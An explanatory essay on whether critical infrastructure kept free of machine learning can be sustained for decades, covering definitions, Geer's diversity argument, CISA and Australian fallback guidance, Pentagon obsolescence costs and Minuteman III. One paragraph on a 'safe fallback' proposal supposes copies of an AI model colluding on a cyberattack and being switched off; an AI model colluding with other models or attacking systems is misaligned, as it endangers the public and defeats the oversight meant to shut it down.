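# Can critical infrastructure kept free of AI be sustained for decades?

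## What a non-AI tier is and why people want one

Critical infrastructure is the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and defense. Computers have run much of it for decades. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as valves, breakers and signals, operational technology. For most of its history, this technology followed fixed rules written by people. Utilities now also use machine learning, software that works out its own rules from data, to forecast demand, spot failing machines and balance loads. Some engineers and officials want part of the infrastructure to remain able to run without machine learning, in case AI systems fail, come under attack or become too dangerous to leave on.

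A non-AI tier is a set of critical systems that their owners deliberately keep free of machine-learned models and that can deliver a minimum service without them. For example, a town's water works might normally use a learned model to forecast demand and schedule the pumps for the hours when electricity is cheap, but keep older equipment that works without the model. When the water in the tower falls below a mark, a float closes a switch, and a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet) starts the pump. A simple controller runs a fixed program that stops the pump if it overheats. The operators know how to test the chlorine and set the dosing by hand. If the town turns the model off, it pays more for electricity but still has running water. Most versions of a non-AI tier rely somewhere on manual operation, which means running equipment by hand and by local controls, without the usual computer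 control.

Nobody has yet kept such a layer going for decades for this purpose. Many old missiles, reactors, subway signals and computers have outlived their makers, but mostly because the replacement was late or money was short. Since nobody planned to keep them as they are, their history is only a limited guide to how a deliberately preserved layer would fare. For example, an owner who plans to keep a relay for forty years can buy forty years of spares, while one who always expects to replace it next year won't buy any.

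### Free of AI in what sense?

On the narrowest reading, "free of AI" means that the controls contain no learned model. Official definitions of AI cover much more than learned models. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, with partners in five other countries, classifies ladder logic as a form of AI that does not learn. Ladder logic is the plain rule diagram that has run industrial controllers for decades, and the water works' overheating rule is a typical use of it. Under that definition, hardly any automated plant would be free of AI. The useful distinction is between rules that a person wrote, which an engineer can read and check, and behavior that software learned from data.

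A plant can also cross that line unintentionally. According to the same guidance, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as anomaly detection, and some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A utility that replaces a failed controller with the vendor's current version could install a learned model without knowing it. The agencies advise owners to require vendors by contract to disclose AI features, and to agree on when the operator can switch them off. A disabled model would still be on the device, so the owner of a non-AI tier would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

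A broader definition of a non-AI tier also covers the tools used to build and maintain it. Someone has to write, test and repair the controller's program, and design a new circuit board when the old one can no longer be bought. If engineers can do that work only with AI tools, the owner cannot maintain the controls once the AI is gone, even though the controls themselves contain no AI. This hardly matters in a three-week outage, but it matters a great deal over thirty years. Any flaw an AI tool introduces also ends up in the system that is meant to keep working when the tool fails.

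The strictest reading of "non-AI" also covers the services that the plant depends on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advice of July 2026, which covers how operators can cut vital systems off from other networks, lists the services that owners tend to overlook: clock signals, name and address lookup, the digital certificates by which machines prove their identity, login systems, backups, storage, and network switches that the plant shares with the office. The agencies behind the list had intruders in mind, but it works equally well as a checklist for AI. If a telephone company routes its traffic with learned models, a water works that connects to its remote pumps over that network depends on AI, however old its own relays are. The water works has no say in how the telephone company runs its network, and telephone companies are retiring the copper lines that would have been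 a simple alternative.

### Two kinds of freeze

An owner can freeze a system in two ways. A strict freeze keeps the original design and parts, so when a relay fails, the staff repair it or fit an identical one. A functional freeze keeps what the system does and how it connects, but allows the parts inside to change. The water works could then install a new controller, as long as the signals from the float and to the pump stayed the same.

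The strict freeze preserves a design whose faults people already know, and it leaves little chance of a learned model being added unnoticed, but the parts eventually run out. A functional freeze allows the use of whatever parts are currently sold, but it requires testing every replacement, and more and more of the controllers on sale contain AI.

Either way, vendors close, merge or drop product lines over the years, and the drawings and test equipment may go with them. Parts also become obsolete, meaning that the maker no longer produces or supports them, often while the maker is thriving. An owner who sees this coming can make a life-of-need buy, a single purchase, before production ends, of all the spares the system should ever need. That requires forecasting failures decades ahead. An owner who misses the date can look for a form-fit-function replacement, a new part with the same size,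 connections and behavior as the old one but different insides. If the documents are missing too, the remaining option is reverse engineering, which means working out the design from the finished item.

Operating systems reach their end of support, the date after which the vendor stops fixing faults and security holes. The software keeps working, but any hole found later stays open, and AI models now find them in large numbers. Skilled staff also retire, and much of what they know was never written down. Owners can stockpile spare relays but not operators. Sustainment is the work of holding off these losses and keeping a fielded system usable, including parts, repair, software, testing and training.

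### Geer's argument

The fullest case for taking on that labor is *A Rubicon* (2018), which predates today's AI systems. Its author, the security analyst Dan Geer, argues that whatever people depend on can hurt them by failing, so total risk rises with total dependence. Dependence can also be indirect. A household that never goes online still depends on the internet if its grocer's deliveries do. Nobody can see all of these indirect dependencies, so people underestimate them, and failures that looked unrelated turn out to be linked. As a result, Geer expects most days to get better and a few to be worse than any before.

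When machines fail by wearing out, a backup copy helps a great deal. If each of two pumps is out of action one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will be out one day in ten thousand. That calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, because whoever can disable one pump's controller can disable the other's at the same time. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems at once, including a system and its backup. Geer goes further and holds that redundancy adds to the danger from an intelligent opponent, since copying a system copies its weaknesses. Protection against an attacker has to come from a different mechanism that does the same job and fails in different ways.

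The argument depends on Geer's claim that old manual mechanisms almost never share failure modes with one another, while software mechanisms almost always do. The essay gives no count to support this claim, which is the step most open to doubt. A hand-run water works and a hand-run substation can rely on the same radio network and fuel supplier, and both can be losing a generation of staff to retirement. But the comparison that matters for a non-AI tier is between older mechanisms and AI, and a float switch plainly has no software flaw in common with a learned scheduling model.

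Geer's final argument is that markets and governments both settle on the most efficient mechanism and abandon the others, so alternatives disappear unless someone protects them. The essay's one worked example is cash. Many merchants would rather not take it, and Geer wrote in 2018 that only Massachusetts required them to. He concludes that a country needs an analog option that is accessible and in constant use.

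The requirement for constant use may be the hardest to meet. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when GPS arrived in the late 1990s, then brought the course back over fears of cyberattack, as Just Security's *Giving Up on Cybersecurity* recounts. That article distinguishes low-tech redundancy, which keeps the old method alongside the new, from technological regression, which gives up the new capability. Most proposals for a non-AI tier call for redundancy, which means people must practice a method they will rarely need.

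Geer was writing about digital systems in general, though the essay does single out machine learning. It argues that nobody should trust a learned algorithm unless people can examine the reasons for its decisions on demand, and that once a society depends on an algorithm whose reasons can't be examined, going back will be costly "if even possible". But a tier of ordinary computers that all ran the same old operating system would be free of AI and still fail Geer's test for backups, since a single flaw could stop every one of them. Taking AI out of a system protects it from faults in AI models, but not from an attacker, human or machine, who knows the operating system.

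Geer also makes a financial argument for keeping the surviving non-digital mechanisms. He describes them as "fully amortized", meaning that society finished paying for them long ago. He argues that keeping them would not take a vast sum, while rebuilding them after they had rotted away would be "unleviable", meaning it would cost more than a government could raise in taxes. He gives no figures. It is hard to dispute that the old systems are paid for, but this proves little, because they still need parts, repairs and people. The argument depends on upkeep being cheap and a rebuild being unaffordable, and both claims can be tested against the record of systems that have run for forty or fifty years. If upkeep costs rise every year as manufacturers disappear, building something new will eventually be cheaper, and Geer's advice to keep the old systems will no longer follow.

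### Keeping the AI and adding a fallback

Many people who worry about AI failures would not give up AI to avoid them. In HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University argues that the efficiency gains are too significant to abandon and that some modern infrastructure is so complex that it requires machine learning. Bailey writes that utilities already use it to balance renewable and conventional sources across thousands of substations. Bailey recommends keeping manual overrides, independent monitoring and clear fallback procedures, so that AI adds to the traditional controls without replacing them.

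That view is closer to Geer's than it first looks, since both would keep the old controls. The open question is how much those controls must be able to do. If a modern grid cannot be balanced without learned models, an operator who switches to manual control will be unable to run it. The fallback would have to be a smaller service, with fewer customers or rolling power cuts, that people and simple rules can manage. This is why a non-AI tier is defined as providing only a minimum service.

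CISA and ASD's ACSC also assume that plants will adopt AI. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to traditional automation or manual operation, and owners to set thresholds at which the plant switches back to non-AI systems. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Owners who followed all this guidance would have a small non-AI tier beneath each AI system. But the guidance is voluntary, and it sets no minimum time that the fallback must be able to run.

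A cheaper idea is to fall back on weaker AI. Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers, much as they require hospitals to have backup power, to prepare and test a plan for switching off a dangerous model and moving its work to an older, weaker and better-trusted one, or to software without AI. Suppose a provider learned that copies of its newest model were colluding on a cyberattack. It would send its customers' requests to the previous model and adjust the instructions to suit, and its customers would call in human experts to keep watch. The proposal is attractive because people will shut down a dangerous model more readily if services keep running, and because the previous model already exists.

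By Geer's standard, though, a weaker model is a poor backup. Both models come from the same company, were probably trained on overlapping data and run in the same kind of data center, so a successful attack on the provider could disable both. Safe fallback helps when one particular model is faulty. An owner who has lost confidence in AI models generally, or whose link to the data center is down, can use only the option without AI, and someone has to have maintained it.

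### What governments have asked for

In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of Ukraine's power grid and cut power to more than 225,000 people. The US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018), observed that the attack could well have been worse, and that Ukraine still ran its grid more manually than most American utilities did. The bill before the committee, S.79, reflected the view that American utilities might want to bring back some manual operation.

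The modest bill authorized $10 million for a two-year pilot at the national laboratories and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Participation was voluntary for companies, and no agency gained any power to regulate. The pilot was to evaluate ways of isolating the most critical energy systems, with "analog and nondigital control systems" listed first. Senator Angus King's *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Included in Finalized 2020 Defense* (2019) described the aim as using "retro" technology and human operators so that an attacker would have to physically touch the equipment. The bill became law that December as part of the annual defense act.

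Congress asked whether analog fallbacks were feasible, but the Department of Energy, which set up a task force, has listed no answer. In June 2022 the department's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) announced the results of two years' work by people from 35 organizations. They had produced 20 new categories of security weakness in industrial controls, a searchable table of more than 75 standards, a reference design for secure control networks, and a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which means designing physical systems so that a cyberattack can do only limited harm. These may be useful, but none of the listed products is an analog or manual fallback, or an evaluation of one. In December 2025 the department's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* page still listed the final report as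 "coming soon". None of this amounts to a finding that analog fallbacks fail.

The engineering strategy did keep part of the original idea. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that helped develop the approach, wants utilities to work out which failures would be catastrophic and then ensure that no digital command can cause them. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever command the controller sends. Micah Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* (2026), makes the laboratory's argument more urgently because AI can now find software flaws too fast for defenders to keep up. Steffenson wants to limit the damage that even a brilliant attack could do, without disconnecting whole systems.

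Steffenson also argues that the economics are shifting, because digital defense keeps getting more expensive while a redesign is a "one-time investment". Like Geer, Steffenson gives no figures. Geer would keep what exists because rebuilding is unaffordable, whereas Steffenson would rebuild the most dangerous parts because defending them as they are costs too much. "One-time" is also doubtful, because a relief valve, like everything else engineers put out of digital reach, needs testing and eventually replacing.

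The most concrete official demand so far comes from the Australian Signals Directorate. Its 2025 guidance, *CI Fortify*, calls for operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, meaning those that keep Australians alive or support national security and economic stability. Operators should also be able to rebuild the vital systems completely from tested offline backups and spare equipment that staff can reach quickly. The directorate acknowledges that isolation will break business processes and that people will have to handle manually much of what used to pass between networks automatically.

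The US agency CISA launched its own version, modeled on the Australian one, on May 5, 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone lines, internet and vendors will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access, and to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months". The program is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) predicts that it will carry weight in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident.

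In the joint advice that followed in July, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each operator to agree on a delivery target with its most critical customers, in megawatts or in millions of gallons a day. They recommend rehearsing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system can miss its dependence on another. They expect operators in a crisis to compete for the same vendors, fuel and chemicals, and they warn that isolated systems fall behind on security fixes. Minimum service is harder to define in some sectors than in others. CISA's acting director Nick Andersen told reporters that a power company with too little capacity can choose which customers to supply, but that water systems do not work that way.

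An operator that met these demands would have a known boundary, a list of dependencies, a delivery target and a practiced crew, which are much of what a non-AI tier needs. It would not yet have a non-AI tier, because CI Fortify isolates a plant from networks, and a learned model running on the plant's own computers would keep working inside the boundary. A non-AI tier must also last much longer. A water works can get through three months with spare relays, a full chlorine store and its existing staff. Over thirty years, it will need operators who are now in primary school and replacement relays that may no longer be made.

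## What the US military pays to replace parts no longer made

The US Department of Defense keeps aircraft, ships and missiles in service for decades, and it has published what it spends when their parts go out of production. Those figures are a useful starting point for estimating the cost of keeping a water works' controls unchanged for thirty years. But the military upgrades old equipment when it can afford to, so its figures cover only the cost of keeping equipment running until the next upgrade, and a non-AI tier may never have one.

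### Why suppliers stop

Much of the research on this problem comes from Peter Sandborn, a mechanical engineer at the University of Maryland. Sandborn's *Software Obsolescence* (2007) says that a part goes out of production either because demand has fallen so low that manufacturers choose to stop making it, or because the materials or technology needed to make it are gone. A manufacturer may consider demand too low because its factory can earn more by making something else, according to *Obsolescence isn’t an uncommon word* (2017), a post on a blog about the cost of electronic systems.

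Parts for the F-22 fighter went out of production before the aircraft entered service. Underwood, Ogden and McConville (2014), in *Comparing Lifecycle Sustainment Strategies in an Electronic Component Obsolescence Environment*, report that Intel committed in the 1980s to long-term plans for supplying the aircraft's i960 processor, which ran at 25 megahertz. By the 1990s the standard was 200 or 300 megahertz, and Intel couldn't afford to keep an old production line running for the few chips the F-22 needed. Several other key suppliers also stopped within three years of the aircraft's initial development.

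The owner of a few hundred pump controllers, unlike a phone company, orders too few chips to influence what suppliers make. In *Sustainment Strategies for System Performance Enhancement*, Sandborn and Lucyshyn (2021) note that critical systems are usually in this position, with parts that come from supply chains that exist for other customers. Newswise's *Trapped on Technology's Trailing Edge*, which announced a 2008 article by Sandborn, repeated an estimate, now too old to use for planning, that 3% of the world's electronic components were going out of production every month and that the Pentagon was spending $10 billion a year on the consequences.

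### Watching the parts list

The Pentagon calls the problem "diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages", or DMSMS. The Department of Defense manual *Management of Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2022) requires each weapon program to follow five steps: prepare, identify problems, assess them, choose a fix and carry it out.

To prepare, the military assembles a team of engineers, logistics staff and contractors and obtains the bill of materials, which lists every part, who makes it and where it sits in the system. The team can't watch everything, so it starts with parts whose loss would endanger safety or the mission, parts that would be expensive to replace, and parts with missing drawings. It then asks manufacturers about these parts, collects discontinuation notices, subscribes to commercial tracking services and uses software that predicts which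 parts will be discontinued next. When the team confirms that a part has been or will be discontinued, it opens a case and alerts the rest of the department within ten business days.

Not every case needs a fix. The team uses the stock on hand, the failure rate, the number of systems in use and the planned retirement date to estimate whether the spares will outlast the system. If they will, the team closes the case. If they won't, it works out the year they will run out and whether to solve the problem at the level of the chip, the circuit board or the whole box. If only one chip on a board is no longer made, a new chip may be enough, but if ten are, replacing the board may be cheaper.

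The manual gives average times from 39,535 past cases: 136 days to bring in a simple substitute, 187 for a life-of-need buy and 644 to replace a system. The figures are rough, because teams disagreed about when a case counted as closed and sometimes put off cases that weren't urgent. But even the quickest fix took longer on average than the three months for which Australia wants operators to be able to run in isolation, so a tier that might have to do so needs its spares in stock beforehand.

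### The nine fixes

Suppose the maker of a chip on the water works' controller board stops producing it. The Pentagon's scheme lists nine solutions, and the cheapest is an approved part, meaning a second chip that the board's drawings already list as acceptable and that is still on sale. The work is then mostly paperwork. A life-of-need buy, in which the owner buys enough chips to last as long as the board is needed, is also simple if the owner acts before the last order date. A simple substitute is an existing chip that meets every requirement without any change to the board. A complex substitute also leaves the board unchanged, but its specifications differ, so engineers must research it and prove that it works.

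The owner can also pay the manufacturer for what the Pentagon calls an extension of production or support. Another option is to repair or refurbish failed items, or reclaim good parts from scrapped ones. If none of this works, someone has to make the chip again, either at a new factory from the original drawings or by reverse engineering. Failing that, engineers redesign the board that holds the chip (the "next higher assembly" in Pentagon terms). The last and most expensive fix is to redesign other equipment, software and connections as well, up to replacing the whole system.

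The costs come from a 2014 survey in which the US Department of Commerce asked more than 50 military offices and contractors about cases they had resolved in the previous two years. Of these, 28 gave usable answers, covering 4,562 cases. The Defense Standardization Program Office (2015) published the number of cases and average cost for each fix. The last column below shows each fix's share of the total cost, calculated by multiplying those two figures.

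| Fix | Cases | Average cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved part | 1,539 | $1,028 | 0.2% |
| Life-of-need buy | 666 | $5,234 | 0.5% |
| Simple substitute | 1,500 | $12,579 | 2.6% |
| Complex substitute | 410 | $25,410 | 1.4% |
| Extension of production or support | 98 | $25,472 | 0.3% |
| Repair, refurbishment or reclamation | 40 | $65,015 | 0.4% |
| New item or source | 127 | $655,411 | 11.5% |
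| Redesign of the next higher assembly | 138 | $1,092,856 | 20.8% |
| Complex redesign or system replacement | 44 | $10,287,964 | 62.3% |

These averages cover engineering, testing, tooling, manuals, training and installation, but not the purchase price of the parts. The omission matters most for the life-of-need buy, where the $5,234 average covers only arranging the purchase. The spares themselves could cost a hundred times that.

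### A few cases cost nearly everything

The nine totals add up to $726.2 million, or about $159,000 a case. Hardly any case costs close to that average. Four out of five fall into the three cheapest classes, which average under $13,000 a case. The 309 cases that needed a new source or a redesign make up 7% of all cases and 95% of the cost.

The average therefore depends heavily on the 44 system replacements. The survey's 95% confidence range for their average cost is $7.1 million to $13.4 million, and that range alone would put the overall average between $129,000 and $190,000 a case. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because organizations could report many similar cases as one averaged entry. The survey received its 4,562 cases as 264 entries, one of which covered 702 cases.

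Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022), in *New DMSMS Resolutions*, adjusted the costs to fiscal 2022 dollars, which raised them by about 15% and brought the mean to about $182,000. They also split the "new item or source" class into three, so the Pentagon now counts eleven fixes. On average, setting up a new source from existing technical data costs $302,000, updating the design with that data costs $880,000, and redeveloping the item without the data costs $1.9 million. The split rests on few data points and some engineering judgment, and they call the new averages preliminary. But the $1.6 million gap between the least and most expensive of the three is a strong reason for anyone planning a freeze to buy the drawings, and the right to use them, along with the equipment.

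A small owner can't count on paying the average. Suppose a utility meets twenty cases over the life of its controls, drawn at random from the same mix. Its expected bill is $3.2 million in the survey's dollars, but it has about a one-in-four chance of meeting no expensive cases and paying less than $200,000. A budget based on the typical case would seem adequate for years, then fall far short when an expensive case came up. This is an argument for many small utilities to share the risk.

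A strict freeze would change this mix of solutions because it rules out substitutes, which solved 42% of the cases in the survey. Some of those cases would become life-of-need buys, if the owner learned in time that production was ending. Others would need a new source at many times the cost. A functional freeze allows substitutes, but the parts on the market differ more from the old design each year, and the substitutes themselves go out of production.

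Several parts on the same board can also become obsolete. The B-52 bomber's data-transfer unit has ten obsolete parts with no known replacements, according to DigiKey's *If B-52s Can Keep Flying, So Can Your “Obsolete” Product*, so the Air Force hired a contractor to design a form-fit-function replacement for the whole unit. The Pentagon's guidebook, *SD 22 DMSMS*, warns that a fix that is cheap at first may be expensive later. If the three costly classes grew from 7% of cases to 14%, with everything else in proportion, the mean cost would rise from $159,000 to about $309,000.

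The survey may overstate the average cost per case for a simple tier, even if it understates how often a frozen one will need the expensive fixes. More than half of its cases came from aircraft, where a new part must pass demanding tests before anyone can fly with it. A float switch and a relay have far fewer parts that can go out of production than a fighter's radar, and a small plant may never need anything like a $10 million redesign.

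### How many spares to buy

A life-of-need buy leaves the design unchanged, as a freeze requires. The Pentagon defines it as buying enough of a part to last until the next technology refresh, or until the equipment that uses the part goes out of production. A strictly frozen tier has no next refresh, so the purchase has to last as long as the tier does.

Take an owner with 400 identical control units, of which 2% fail each year, who wants to run them for 25 years and will replace each failed unit without repairing it. The expected number of failures is

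400 × 0.02 × 25 = 200.

An owner who expects 200 failures and buys exactly 200 spares has roughly an even chance of running out. If units fail independently and at a constant rate, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 14 here. To be 95% confident of having enough, the owner adds 1.645 standard deviations and buys about 223 spares.

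The extra 23 spares cover bad luck, but they are far too few if the failure rate is higher than expected or the units stay in service longer. If aging doubles the rate to 4% for the whole period, the owner needs about 400 spares. If the rate climbs steadily from 2% to 4%, the owner needs about 300. Keeping the units for 40 years at the original rate takes 320.

Common practice is cruder. Sandborn and Goudarzi (2015), in *A Real Options Approach to Quantity and Cost Optimization*, describe engineers who forecast demand as best they can and then add 10% to 50%, often adding more after they have run short. For the 400 units, that means buying between 220 and 300. The extra parts are mainly there in case the system stays in service longer than planned, and few organizations know how much protection they provide.

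Spares also deteriorate on the shelf. Spartronics, a contract manufacturer, warns that stored electronic components have a finite life and that repair rates may rise as equipment ages, so an owner could use up spares faster as the stock deteriorates. No single decay rate applies to every kind of part, but even a low one matters. If 1% of the remaining stock spoiled each year, the owner who expects 200 failures would need to start with 227 spares to cover them, before adding a safety margin.

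Buying all the spares at once creates another weakness. The Poisson calculation assumes that units fail independently, but spares from a single production batch can share a defect or all be counterfeit, which could make them fail together. Counterfeits include used chips that someone has stripped from scrap, cleaned and marked as new. An owner who has missed the last order date and turned to brokers is more likely to encounter them. The best protection is buying from the original maker while it still sells the part, followed by testing a sample on arrival and again every few years. According to Sandborn and Goudarzi, owners with leftover parts may even have to pay to destroy them to keep them out of the counterfeit trade.

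Buying too many parts also costs the owner, who ties up money, pays for storage and insurance, and may throw the surplus away. In Sandborn and Goudarzi's worked example, a $110 part costs $38.50 a year to hold, so three years of storage cost more than the part did. A thousand systems need an average of 5,445 replacement parts over 40 years, but the model's cheapest purchase is 3,047, enough for about 23 years. That exact number is hard to trust because the example charges a one-time $110,000 penalty for running out, which is less than a third of the price of the 3,047 parts, so buying none would cost even less on the stated inputs.

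The right number of spares to buy still depends on what running out would cost. Sandborn and Goudarzi note that for long-lived systems, running out usually costs much more than over-buying. The cost could be higher still for a non-AI tier, if the only controllers left on the market contain learned models. The owner of such a tier should buy more spares than an ordinary cost calculation recommends. Owners of similar plants can also pool their spares, as nuclear plants do.

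### Living on the stockpile

*An Evaluation of End of Maintenance Dates and Lifetime Buy Estimations* (Konoza, 2012), a master's thesis that Sandborn supervised, simulated how long a real electronic system could run on its existing spares. The system had been in service since 1993 and had 117,000 circuit cards of 70 types. Konoza fixed the stock of spares from January 2011 and used the parts' failure records to generate hundreds of possible futures. Each simulation drew down the spares until a card failed that nobody could repair or replace, which happened after 17.5 years on average.

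Redesigning the worst card delayed the first failure by about 0.2 years at most, because the spares for another card ran out soon afterward. Salvaging good parts from discarded cards delayed it by only about 0.3 years, but helped much more in the long run. By 2050 it had cut the number of card types with at least one unsupportable card from 41 to 22.

Konoza also counted the redesigns needed to keep everything working until 2050. Ten card types would need redesigning if parts that had never failed kept working, and 39 would if those parts all began failing immediately. At the $1.5 million Konoza assumed for each redesign, the total would be between $15 million and $58.5 million. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about parts with no failure history. An owner planning a forty-year freeze will face similar uncertainty, because the most reliable parts have the least failure data.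 The simulation also assumed that parts don't decay in storage, so even the higher count could be too low.

### Repairing, stockpiling or redesigning

Underwood and colleagues, two of them at the Air Force Institute of Technology, used a simulation to compare three strategies for a fleet of 96 aircraft over 30 years. They based it on three memory cards from the F-16 fighter's radar. Each simulated aircraft flew a three-hour mission every three days, and its cards were tested before and after each flight. The cards became more likely to fail as they accumulated hours and the technology aged.

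The first strategy, which the paper calls re-engineering, was mostly repair. The Air Force kept fixing the same cards, and repair costs rose by 3% a year. Under programmed redesign, it upgraded the cards every five years and replaced them at fifteen, which reset their age and repair costs. Under the third strategy, a life-of-need buy, it bought all the cards at the start and threw each one away when it failed. Over 30 years, the repair strategy cost $17.3 million, programmed redesign $11.8 million and the life-of-need buy $37.1 million. The average time between failures fell from about 3,200 hours in the first decade to about 2,000 in the second under the repair strategy, but stayed near 3,600 under programmed redesign.

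The comparison is unfair to the stockpile, so the result is less discouraging for a strict freeze than it looks. Under that strategy the Air Force bought 3,708 new cards at $8,000 to $12,000 each instead of repairing failed ones, even though a repair cost $1,000 to $3,000 at the start. An owner who stockpiled chips and used them to repair the cards would spend far less, but would have to maintain the skills and test equipment for as long as the chips lasted.

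The comparison is also biased toward redesign. Underwood and colleagues assume that new technology restores reliability and resets repair costs, and much of the simulation's result follows from that assumption. They count an upgrade as $2,000 to $2,400 a card, which they acknowledge leaves out the cost of designing it. In the 2014 survey, redesigning an assembly cost $1.09 million on average. Redesigning each of the three cards just twice would cost $6.6 million, more than the $5.5 million that programmed redesign saves over repair.

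Design costs stay about the same however many cards the owner builds, so the conclusion depends on the size of the fleet. With ten times as many aircraft, the saving would be about $55 million and the design bill would hardly change. One town's water works could not afford to redesign its controller every five years, but several hundred towns could if they shared one controller design. Their controllers would then all have the same flaws, which Geer warns against in arguing for diverse mechanisms.

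### Buying chips after the maker has stopped

An owner who has missed the last order date can sometimes avoid brokers by buying from companies that specialize in chips other makers have dropped, such as Rochester Electronics and Lansdale Semiconductor. Some manufacturers arrange such a source in advance. Zarlink Semiconductor in Britain, for example, named Rochester as the guaranteed source for its discontinued chips, according to Underwood and colleagues.

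Sandborn and Goudarzi describe how Rochester buys and stores whole wafers of unpackaged chips, then packages and tests the chips when they are needed. This way, the company doesn't have to guess how many finished chips its customers will want. Storage costs are negligible, and Rochester puts off most of the expense until it needs the chip. But it can't fully test a chip before packaging it, so some turn out to be bad. The packages can also run out. In 2015 only four companies made the package bodies that Rochester needed.

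The Pentagon also has its own source, the generalized emulation of microcircuits program, which since 1988 has made new circuits that behave like discontinued ones. Underwood and colleagues report that it made 45,000 circuits in 12 years and that relying on such old technology costs 50% to 500% more than the original part. That supply is small and expensive for a weapons program that needs thousands of chips a year. But for a frozen tier that needs a few hundred, paying six times the price of a $110 chip is trivial compared with redesigning a board, provided someone has already emulated that chip. These figures are around twenty years old, and the program depends on continued funding and a factory that can still make the circuits.

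AI may be making the supply of older parts worse. Data centers for AI need huge numbers of chips, and a manufacturer with limited capacity will favor the products that earn the most. Dasenic's *Obsolete Components in 2026*, a blog post by a parts distributor, reports that 621,909 electronic components went out of production in 2025, about a third more than in 2023, and describes the memory shortage as the worst since 2021. The counts come from Z2Data, a company that tracks parts. They are consistent with AI demand squeezing out older parts, but they don't show why the makers stopped. Memory is probably where a frozen tier is most exposed, because AI systems need it in bulk. Relays and simple control chips from old production lines compete much less directly with the parts AI systems need.

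Z2Data also reports that manufacturers issued no notice for 52% of the parts that went out of production in 2025. An owner who waits for a notice before making a life-of-need buy could miss the last order date about half the time, and would do better to buy the spares with the equipment.

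## Minuteman III: missiles built for ten years and kept for more than fifty

The Minuteman III is the nuclear missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos on the Great Plains. The Air Force first deployed it in 1970 and planned to use it for ten years. It is still on alert, and the Air Force may need it until 2050. Few owners have had a stronger reason to keep an old system working, or more money to do it, so a water utility should not expect to do as well.

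The fullest public account of the system's condition is *ICBM Modernization* (2025), the unclassified version of a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Besides the missiles, the Air Force has to maintain more than 600 facilities in five states. These include 450 silos, 400 of which held missiles when GAO reported, and 45 underground launch control centers. Hardened cables connect the silos to the centers. Nobody works in the silos, but two officers staff each center at all hours and control ten silos from it.

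### Renewal in pieces

The Air Force has replaced or updated many of the missile's component systems several times since 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The most recent program, in the late 2000s, included a new booster (the rocket motors that lift the missile) and a new guidance computer. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that the Air Force foresaw possible reliability problems with both over the following decade, as they reached the end of their intended lives.

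This is closer to a functional freeze than a strict one. The missile does the same job from the same silos, but with different motors and a different computer, so its long service doesn't show how long a missile with its original 1970 parts would have lasted. Even the term "functional freeze" doesn't fit perfectly, because some of the programs also made the missile more accurate.

The renewal now covers most of the system. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026), Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told a House subcommittee that the Air Force was dealing with obsolescence in the missile, ground equipment, communications, secondary launch system and cryptographic equipment. He called this work a "temporary bridge" to the next missile.

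The cost of keeping Minuteman III in service is hard to separate from the cost of other nuclear weapons. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects the United States to spend $357 billion, about $36 billion a year, on operating and sustaining its nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034. That sum includes submarines, bombers and forces not yet in service, so it is only a very loose upper limit on the cost of keeping Minuteman III.

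### A retirement date that keeps moving

The original plan was to retire the missile around 1980, and later upgrades were meant to carry it through 2030. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* recounts that in 2021 the Air Force told Congress the missile's service life would end in 2036, and the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Charles Richard, told reporters, "You cannot life-extend Minuteman III." Four years later, GAO reported that the Minuteman III program office considered it feasible to operate the missile until 2050. Program officials said that the missile itself was performing well and that they had enough missiles and parts to keep the required number on alert until then.

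The biggest change in those four years was to the replacement's schedule. In 2021, officials were defending plans for a new missile and had reason to stress the old one's limits. By 2025 the new missile was years late, which gave them reason to be optimistic about the old one. These incentives don't make either estimate wrong, but an owner should be wary of an end-of-life date from anyone who is selling a replacement, or who needs the old system to last because they have no replacement.

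The Air Force would say that it has been consistent, because it distinguishes between sustaining the missile until a replacement arrives and extending its life for the long term. *GAO* (Liang, 2025), an article in *Arms Control Today*, quotes Gebara as saying that a long-term extension "still does not make sense for Minuteman". According to Liang, the Air Force's cost argument assumed that the country would need land-based missiles until 2075 and that an extension would require replacing major components. An extension may be enough if the missiles are needed only until 2050, but if they are needed until 2075, it may only postpone the replacement, and the government would pay for both. The Federation of American Scientists considers the assumptions behind the Air Force's 2016 cost analysis flawed and possibly skewed toward replacement.

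The owner of a non-AI tier would face the same choice. An owner who wants a fallback for twenty years, until there is more reason to trust AI systems, can reasonably patch what exists, but one who wants a permanent fallback has to budget for replacing it.

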